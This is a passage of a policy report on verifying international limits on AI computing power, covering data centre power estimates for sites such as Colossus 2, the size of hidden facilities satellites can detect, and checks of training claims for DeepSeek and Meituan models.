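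Running the turbines without permits was not necessarily illegal. Mississippi's regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year because it considers them mobile. SELC argues that federal law treats them as stationary because they cannot move under their own power. The exemption matters for verification mainly because more than a gigawatt of generating capacity could operate without the permit documents that analysts normally use.

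xAI did have a permit for a different set of machines. In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, and in November its permit board upheld the decision, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports. None of the 41 had arrived by mid-May. An analyst who had read the permit and assumed that the turbines were running would have got nearly the right total, but only by coincidence.

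### The owner's figures

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as a gigawatt-scale cluster. Satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power that month at 239 MW.

SpaceX later gave more careful figures in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The S-1 describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors using 210 MW, a second of the same size using 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 processors and more than 400 MW. The total is at least 830 MW. Epoch AI interprets this as server power alone and estimates total IT power at 946 MW.

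Two physical checks give similar estimates of how much IT power the site could support by mid-June 2026, about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the turbines. The checks aren't entirely independent, because Epoch's analysts already had the company's figures when they did the calculations. But if the data center had only a third of the claimed capacity, the shortfall would have been obvious, as it was in January.

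Epoch still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in November 2026, second to a 1,037 MW Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. The figure may already be too low, since the latest high-resolution image in Epoch's August record was from June 23. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that SpaceXAI was heading for 1.44 million chips in operation and building a 1.2 GW power plant. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) describes further buildings on both sides of the state line, one of which takes about five months to build. At that speed, an estimate based on images from June can be badly out of date by December.

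### Why megawatts do not determine computing capacity

Suppose an analyst has measured a site's IT power perfectly. Its computing capacity could still be more than twice as large as that of another site with the same power:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
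| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

At Omaha's ratio of computing to power, Horinger would have about 143,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates only 81,000 because it believes Horinger uses Ascend chips, which do less computing per watt than Google's, and satellite images can't show that difference.

The ratio can change just as much within one site. Epoch AI lists equal power for Google's three operating buildings in Omaha, but it estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which probably opened in June 2026, has 111,000. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with newer ones, the building's computing capacity could nearly triple with no change in its power supply.

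These ratios are mostly assumptions. For most sites, Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* multiplies peak power by the efficiency of the chips the owner is most likely to have. Omaha and Horinger therefore illustrate how much the choice of chip matters, but they are not independent measurements of it. The Colossus figures are firmer because the company disclosed the types and numbers of its chips.

Power draw can still put an upper limit on a site's computing capacity. If the most efficient chips a state could have obtained provide 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 100 MW site has at most about 118,000, although the true number might be 48,000. The limit would have to rise as chips improved. An agreement could instead cap megawatts, which would be easier to check, but its parties could still add computing capacity by upgrading their chips.

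### What the shape of the load reveals

A record of power use over time contains more information than a single figure. A data center that serves users handles many small, unrelated requests, so its load tends to change gradually as people wake up and go to bed. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step, pause together to exchange results, and start again. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes loads that drop from full power to nearly idle in fractions of a second.

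Steady demand around the clock is weak evidence of AI, because aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines have it too. Large synchronized swings in power use are more distinctive. Few measurements have been published, but Meta reported in 2024 that training runs like those for its Llama 3 models could make a data center's power use jump by tens of megawatts at once.

Companies' spending on batteries is indirect evidence that the swings are a real problem. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that Tesla has sold xAI about $430 million of batteries for Colossus. Batteries respond within milliseconds, much faster than any turbine can. The developers of a planned data center in West Virginia also consider them essential for "handling rapid AI load swings."

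The same batteries hide the evidence from verifiers. They supply power when the chips suddenly need more and recharge when the chips pause, so a meter upstream of the batteries records a much smoother load. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, workers are already installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, enough to supply 946 MW for about six hours. Operators can also smooth the load by having the chips do meaningless calculations during pauses. Both measures are ordinary engineering, so an inspector could not treat a smooth load as a sign of cheating.

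A utility's billing meter typically records total use over intervals of many minutes, which would average out swings that last less than a second. Its readings could still distinguish a site running at half capacity from one running near full capacity. The data center's operator has records with much finer time resolution, and a grid operator may have some if the swings are large enough to disturb the network.

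A foreign state can't obtain any of these records by satellite. It would have to steal them or get them from the host government. Inspectors with access to the site could install their own instruments, but they would have to place them between the batteries and the chips to see the swings in power draw.

### When the power never passes through the grid

Verifiers can't ask a utility how much power Colossus 2 draws, because its electricity is generated on the owner's side of the utility's meter. American developers are increasingly planning to use this "behind-the-meter" power because a grid connection can take years. Thomas identified 59 US data centers with plans for about 90 GW of it, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. Only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, three quarters of it at the Colossus sites.

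A data center that generates its own power needs equipment that a grid-connected site would not have. Large gas turbines have exhaust stacks and air filters, and operators usually line them up in rows. Thomas identified projects partly from air permits, then checked satellite images to see whether construction had started.

If the turbines are 35% efficient, generating 1.3 GW of electricity takes about 3.7 GW worth of gas, or more than 8 million cubic meters a day. The gas supplier's meter would then be a fairly good substitute for an electricity meter, although a foreign state would have just as much trouble getting the readings. The other 2.4 GW escapes as heat at the power plant, on top of the data center's own heat, so a thermal satellite would be more likely to detect this site than a grid-connected one of the same size.

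Some newer equipment would be harder to recognize. Meta plans to power a data center in El Paso, Texas, with 813 small gas generators of 450 kilowatts each, which an analyst might mistake for ordinary backup units. Oracle plans up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells at a site in New Mexico. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas without burning it and emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, so they are less likely to provoke the kind of local opposition that led to the flights over Memphis.

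Governments can also reduce the paper trail. Ohio passed a law in 2025 that allows approval of behind-the-meter plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. A government that wanted to conceal a data center could also classify the permits, build the power plant some distance away, and bury the cables. Satellites would probably still find the plant, but analysts would have to work out what it was powering.

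## Undeclared data centers: what size can be found

Neither Huawei nor xAI tried to hide its data centers. A state secretly breaking an agreement would try to hide its data center, and verifiers would have to find it among all the other buildings in the country. Their chances of finding it would depend mostly on its size.

### From 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a data center's heat load is about the same as its power draw. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the cooling equipment, the main visible sign of a data center, changes with size:

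| H100-equivalents | Heat load | Typical cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 to 150 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | A small share of the data centers in the next row, plus smelters and large cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses |
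| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centers, plus hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of businesses in the United States alone |

The lower three heat loads assume one kilowatt per H100. For 100,000 H100s, Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, also count the network switches and reach about 150 MW. The largest sites are much bigger. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

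Data centers below about 10 MW are harder to recognize by sight because operators switch to different equipment. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore a good clue that it is a data center. The absence of towers is only weak evidence against a data center, since Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside.

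A 1 MW data center usually has an air-cooled chiller, a long box on the roof or beside the building, of the same kind that hospitals and hotels use. A 0.1 MW data center fits into a 12-meter container, and its outdoor units look like the air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft could take sharper pictures from more angles, but they would need access to the country's airspace, and their pictures would still show only the outside.

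Electricity records have a similar limit, because many other customers draw 10 MW day and night. The US government, for example, has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

Because these limits are in megawatts, the amount of computing a state can hide below them grows as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues for three years, 10 MW of the newest chips will provide about 41,000 H100-equivalents. A state using less efficient chips could hide less. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch estimates for Horinger, 10 MW provides only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

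### One classifier and four misses

The best evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from *Data Center Classifier*, a program that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

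Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Even a program that finds half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook another building for a data center.

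The evidence for the 10 MW detection limit is admittedly weak. A single open-source study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. The limit is just as likely to be too low, because it assumes that nobody is hiding the site.

### How false alarms add up

A search program can find every hidden data center and still be nearly useless if it also flags thousands of other buildings. Suppose a country has 5 million commercial buildings, and 3% of them have a cooling tower, roughly as in the United States. That leaves 150,000 candidates. Suppose also that the state has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents in ten sites of 10 MW each.

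If the program flags all ten sites and only 1% of the innocent buildings, analysts have 1,510 buildings to investigate, and fewer than 1 in 150 is a hidden data center. They then check the list against electricity records, which we assume clear 95% of the innocent buildings but also one of the hidden sites.

The state could instead split the same chips among 100 sites of 1 MW. The number of candidates happens to be the same, because about 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers. But the program should perform much worse, since a data center's chillers look like anyone else's. The right-hand column assumes that it finds half the hidden sites and flags 10% of innocent buildings, and that electricity records clear only half of those:

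| | Ten sites of 10 MW | 100 sites of 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sites flagged | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent buildings flagged | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Hidden sites left after checking electricity records | 9 | 45 |
| Innocent buildings left | 75 | 7,500 |
| Chance that an inspection finds a hidden site | 11% | 0.6% |

If the agreement allowed 20 inspections a year, visiting all 84 buildings on the first list would take just over four years, and visiting all those on the second would take more than 370. Inspectors would not need to visit every building, since one confirmed site would prove a violation. They could expect to find one within about the first eight visits on the first list, but it would take well over a hundred on the second. Every fruitless visit to a private factory or hospital would also make the host government less willing to allow the next.

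These rates are assumptions, and better images could improve them a lot. For example, analysts could measure the towers and discard buildings whose cooling is too small for 10 MW. But a tip about the location would help more than almost any improvement to the program. If a tip narrowed the search to a district with 1,000 candidates, a 1% error rate would produce only about ten false alarms. Epoch AI's analysts already search an area by eye when they know only a site's city or county. They also expect to miss some data centers. 404 Media quotes them as saying that some are so obscure that no news story, rumor or existing database mentions them.

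### Under the sea

A state could try to avoid this kind of search by putting its data center somewhere other than a building. Companies have placed small data centers on the seabed, in steel capsules cooled by the surrounding water. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed.

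They estimate that the site would need 150 to 200 MW, at least 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule used. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than anyone is independently known to have put underwater, the site would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Cooling would be manageable, and so would power, since existing submarine cables carry far larger loads.

Repairs would be much harder underwater. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common faults require somebody to unplug a part or clean a cable. Microsoft's underwater servers failed at an eighth of the rate of those on land, but a sealed capsule does not protect optical connections in the same way. A state could install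 many spare chips and connections, at considerable cost and delay.

Once the site was running, its heat would be difficult to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the water as follows:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

In the case most favorable to detection, 200 MW of waste heat enters a strip of water 100 meters wide and mixes through the top 10 meters. A current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, even 150 MW from a wider cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a state hiding a data center would do better to choose rough water.

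Sound is a slightly better clue. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone could probably pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so a foreign navy would usually have to enter them to hear it. Ships' generators and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, and telling them apart from a data center would probably require an underwater drone with sonar, which the host could detect.

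Construction is the easiest phase to observe. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay large enough power cables. The ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can help identify a ship that has switched its transponder off. The capsules would probably come from one of a few dozen shipyards, which satellites can also watch. But a cable laid before the agreement, or disguised as part of a commercial project, might go unnoticed. Verifiers would then have to hope to notice the repair ships.

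Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a data center on land would be much easier. They examine the land options only briefly, but the difficulty of repairs alone makes their conclusion convincing.

### Disguised and underground sites

The simplest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where server deliveries by normal freight and staff coming and going attract little attention. A mine or an excavated hall hides more, and a state can pass the digging off as mining or civil engineering. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods of detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data center from other underground facilities.

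Beijing Military City, a Chinese military construction project, shows how hard it is to settle a suspicion that a site hides a data center. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that the project may conceal a data center for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but notes that China would try to hide it if it existed. That is a weak basis for suspicion because the same is true of any closed site. The suspicion would also be difficult to dispel, because few governments would let foreign inspectors into what Webster thinks is probably a fortified command center.

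An underground data center still needs electricity and has to get rid of its heat. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would normally need high-voltage lines and a substation to connect to the grid, and satellites can see both. A state could avoid these by generating power on site. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state with such reactors might be able to power a secret site. Gas turbines are easier to get, but they need fuel and exhausts. A 10 MW site would have a grid connection that looks like an ordinary factory's.

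Inspectors could realistically check whether any aluminum smelter drawing more than 100 MW has been secretly converted into a data center, since these plants are large and well known. If the threshold were 10 MW, they would also have to consider paper mills, chemical plants and university campuses, and there would be too many buildings to inspect them all.

Ground sensors could help investigate an already suspected site. They can detect vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but only from nearby, and the operator can dampen the vibrations. Intercepting communications is less promising because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the data center's internal network, and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet.

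Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods, because a site that looks like a warehouse may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If satellite images and electricity records each missed 30% of hidden sites independently, only 9% would escape both. In practice the share would be higher, because a state that buried its data center and generated its own power could evade both. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that verifiers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

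### People who know

A large secret site also needs people to build, run and supply it, and any of them might reveal it. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government or an inspector, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 95% with 3,000 people and 5% with 50. So human sources, like satellites, are more likely to reveal large sites than small ones.

The calculation is optimistic about large sites because it assumes that all 3,000 people know what they are working on. Construction workers who think they are building a bunker have nothing to report, and an electrician may not know which chips are in the racks. Each person's chance of talking may also be lower than 0.1% a year in a closely watched military program.

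Verifiers can improve their chances of finding an undeclared data center if they also seek information from staff at AI developers and chip producers. Scher and Thiergart think this work with human sources could be ready in under a year. Some proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work. If several leading researchers left their jobs without an obvious new employer, that would be a reason to look more closely.

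*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable because it will flood other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. The article also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. A state with extensive surveillance would be well placed to do this.

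### Keeping chips away from a secret site

If an undeclared data center is too hard to find, verifiers can try to make sure that there are no chips to put in it. This approach is central to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) predicts that the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide and they could trace the rest through sales records.

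The remaining 1.5% could still be many chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the agreement. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. That is the same order of magnitude as the stock of untraced chips today, and Epoch AI's range for chips already smuggled into China goes up to 1.6 million.

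But a state that had diverted so many chips would have trouble hiding them all. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, the chips would need about 1,270 MW, a third more than Colossus 2, although chips made later in the decade would need less. The state could divide them among 127 sites of 10 MW each. If verifiers had only a 2% chance of finding each site in a given year, they would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one that year, assuming the chances were independent.

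A state satisfied with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only one such site, and would probably keep it hidden for years. Tracking new chips would limit how long the site remained useful, because the cluster would shrink as its chips failed unless the state had a secret supply of replacements.

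## Training runs judged from outside: DeepSeek and Meituan

Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. The easiest evidence to get about a training run is the developer's own account, and some Chinese developers have published fairly detailed ones. Outsiders can test these accounts with simple arithmetic, because training a given model takes a predictable number of operations and a chip can perform only so many per second.

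### The calculation for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training stage, called pretraining, used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s.

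Each active parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. The run therefore needed about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It exchanges data with other chips more slowly but computes just as fast, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, point out. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, DeepSeek's chips could have performed at most:

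2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The claim implies that DeepSeek used about 35% of the chips' peak speed. That is believable, since chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process about twice as fast. Utilization is about 17% of that higher peak.

The same arithmetic could expose a developer that exaggerated its efficiency. If DeepSeek had claimed to use only 300,000 hours of chip time, the claim would have been impossible even with the chips running at their peak 8-bit speed.

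But a developer breaking a limit on computing would understate the whole run, and the check is much weaker against that. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many tokens and hours as it reported, halving both figures would have left the implied utilization at 35%. DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but nobody can read the number of training tokens from the file.

Passing the check shows that the run was possible as described, but not that DeepSeek used H800s or that this was its only run. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. By that estimate, the technical report, even if accurate, covers the use of only about 4% of those chips for two months. The published cost of $5.6 million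 also leaves out earlier research and experiments.

### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released the model LongCat-2.0 on June 30, 2026. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan also claimed to be the first to do this with a trillion-parameter model.

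The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives two of the three inputs for the calculation. The third, chip time, is only "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least 2 million, and the accelerators were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, the comparison with V3 is as follows:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | About 48 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | More than 35 trillion |
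| Operations needed | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time | 111,000 chip-days | At least 2 million chip-days |
| Most the chips could have done | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | At least 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Implied utilization | 35% | About 16% or less |

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested Meituan's claim by estimating how much chip time the training run would need. He assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed while training, the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. He also assumed that failures, restarts and communication delays took up 25% to 60% of the time. His central estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. He concludes that Meituan's account is technically feasible and internally consistent.

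That seems right, but the account is vague enough to fit many other explanations. At 30% utilization and with no lost time, 2 million accelerator-days would train LongCat-2.0 almost twice. An outsider can't tell whether Meituan lost half its chip time to faults or used it for a second model. Meituan hasn't published the run's duration, utilization or failure rate.

It is also unclear which chips Meituan used. *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026) found that Meituan's launch post mentions "over 50K AI ASICs", meaning chips designed for AI, but never calls them Chinese or names a manufacturer. The post does reveal that each chip has much less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham thinks this rules out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and points to the 910B or a similar chip with 64.

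According to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, Chinese media and online commenters had concluded that Meituan used the 910C, partly because of a clue that there were 64 gigabytes of memory *per die*. If Meituan counted each of a 910C's two dies as an accelerator, its cluster could have been 25,000 910Cs. That cluster would have the same total memory and computing speed as 50,000 910Bs, so the FLOP calculation can't distinguish between the two.

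It can't rule out Nvidia chips either, since about 11,000 H100s could have done the same work in a month at V3's utilization. The best evidence against Nvidia chips is the design of the model and its training setup, which Cunningham thinks Meituan built around the limitations of weaker Chinese accelerators. A company could fake that, but it would be expensive to do just to support a public claim.

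The calculation is more useful for judging whether a run crossed a compute threshold. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Meituan would have needed about 350 trillion tokens to reach that with 48 billion active parameters. That is ten times the figure it published, so a modest lie about the data would not change the answer. The margin is smaller for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold at about 160 trillion tokens, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many it used. These figures cover only pretraining, and later stages add to the total.

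### What the leaked remarks add about DeepSeek

The main dispute about DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is which chips the company used. In February 2026, two months before the preview release, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia but declined to say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

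Reuters later reported that some of V4's training was done on Huawei's Ascend chips. Both accounts could be true, because "training" covers several stages. Developers first pretrain a model, then refine it in post-training. Much of post-training involves generating answers with copies of the model and scoring them, which demands less of the connections between chips than pretraining does. A Huawei-led group says it post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is some evidence that Ascends can handle post-training, but it doesn't indicate where DeepSeek did the pretraining.

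In July 2026, minutes of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors appeared online. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, and that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in total, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

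Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. But DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after the minutes spread, partly because the reports frustrated Liang, according to people cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The minutes are therefore unlikely to be a complete forgery, though individual figures could still be wrong.

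Liang reportedly equated the 16,000 Ascends with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving users. For training, he estimates that one GB300, a recent Blackwell model, does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so the fleet would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. He concludes that the fleet could handle DeepSeek's user traffic and much of its post-training, but that this does not show that V4 was pretrained on Huawei hardware.

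The total of 20,000 is hard to reconcile with the older estimate by Patel and colleagues. Their estimate of 50,000 chips included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the rest were H20s, a much slower model for the Chinese market, the whole stock was equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s in January 2025. By Liang's account, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s until mid-2026. High-Flyer's share of the chips may explain the gap, or one of the figures may be wrong.

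The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says DeepSeek likely trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. The remark about noncompliant chips is consistent with this, and Cunningham also thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs. Nvidia chips are therefore the better guess for V4's pretraining, but the public evidence consists of a statement from an official who wouldn't explain the source and an unauthenticated leak.

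DeepSeek would not have needed a conspicuous building either. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to Nugraha. If DeepSeek used as many tokens as Meituan, 4,000 Blackwells could have finished the pretraining in under six weeks at V3's utilization. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, those chips would draw about 8.5 MW, a range where satellite searches become unreliable.

### Rented chips

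A developer can also train a model without owning any chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, remotely used about 2,300 Blackwells in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent has a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Blackwells. An analyst who found one of these data centers and attributed the training run to its owner would name the wrong company and country.

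At V3's utilization, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could perform all the operations in LongCat-2.0's pretraining in about nine weeks. Tan considers them enough to refine leading models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones, which may be true of the largest American models but underestimates what the chips can do.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can remotely use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (600,000 to 1.8 million). This is the largest and least certain part of its 2.8 million estimate for all computing available to China. ChinaTalk doubts that the companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because communication over long distances is slow. This is unconvincing, since the chips that need to exchange data quickly are all in the same building, and Alibaba and ByteDance have apparently done large training runs on rented chips abroad. A reader commenting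 on the article suggests that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle.

Cloud companies have much of the information that outsiders lack, including the customer's billing details, the number and type of chips reserved, and the contract length. They can use these to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, as in the V3 example. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. They share little of this information voluntarily. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

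Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks already do. Tan describes a US bill, passed by the House of Representatives, that would treat remote access to chips as an export and could lead to such checks. When Tan wrote in May 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips even inside the United States, but the Commerce Department's rule of November 19 also targets remote access.

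Customer checks, like TSMC's checks on Sophgo, can miss the real customer if a shell company signs the contract. A customer can also hide a project's size by renting from several providers. Tan suggests auditing customers whose use exceeds a threshold, but that catches a divided project only if someone adds up all the providers' records and recognizes that they belong to the same customer.

### Training across several sites

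Some post-training work is easy to divide this way because separate data centers can generate answers with their own copies of the model and send back only the results. Pretraining is harder to divide because the chips have to keep combining their updates. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, so one full set of updates, at two bytes each, is 3.2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes more than four minutes. That is too slow to do after every training step, which usually takes seconds, but tolerable if each site trains its own copy for an hour or more before combining results. The copies diverge in the meantime, which can make the model learn less from the same data.

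Companies have already trained models across sites in both ways. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model in 2023, across several data centers synchronized over its own fast network. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over ordinary internet connections, using up to 112 H100s on three continents and combining results only occasionally. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of LongCat-2.0's total. Both results are old for this field, so verifiers should treat them as the minimum a state could do in late 2026.

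If a state can link its sites to train one model, a search for one very large building may miss a very large training run. A 10 MW data center with chips as efficient as Colossus 2's has about 11,800 H100-equivalents. At V3's utilization, it would take a little over nine months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Four such sites would take about ten weeks, plus any time lost to slow connections and to copies of the model drifting apart. Each site would be about as hard to recognize as a single hidden site of that size, but the state would have to hide all four.

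Linked sites also have to exchange data, which a single isolated data center does not. An intelligence agency with access to the cables might notice terabytes moving between the same few buildings at regular intervals. The operator could encrypt the traffic and spread it out so that it looked much like a company's file backups.

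## What a chip can report about itself

If AI chips could prove where they were and what they were doing, verifiers would rely less on satellite images and sales records. The United States is already trying to get proof of where its exported chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, who said that the Bureau of Industry and Security had "no reliable way" to know where exported chips end up. The leading proposal is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a message.

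### Distance from response time

A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored in the hardware, and sends back the signature. The server uses the matching public key to confirm which chip answered. The server picks a new number each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

The server also records how long the answer took. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 km a second and have to travel both ways, so:

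greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

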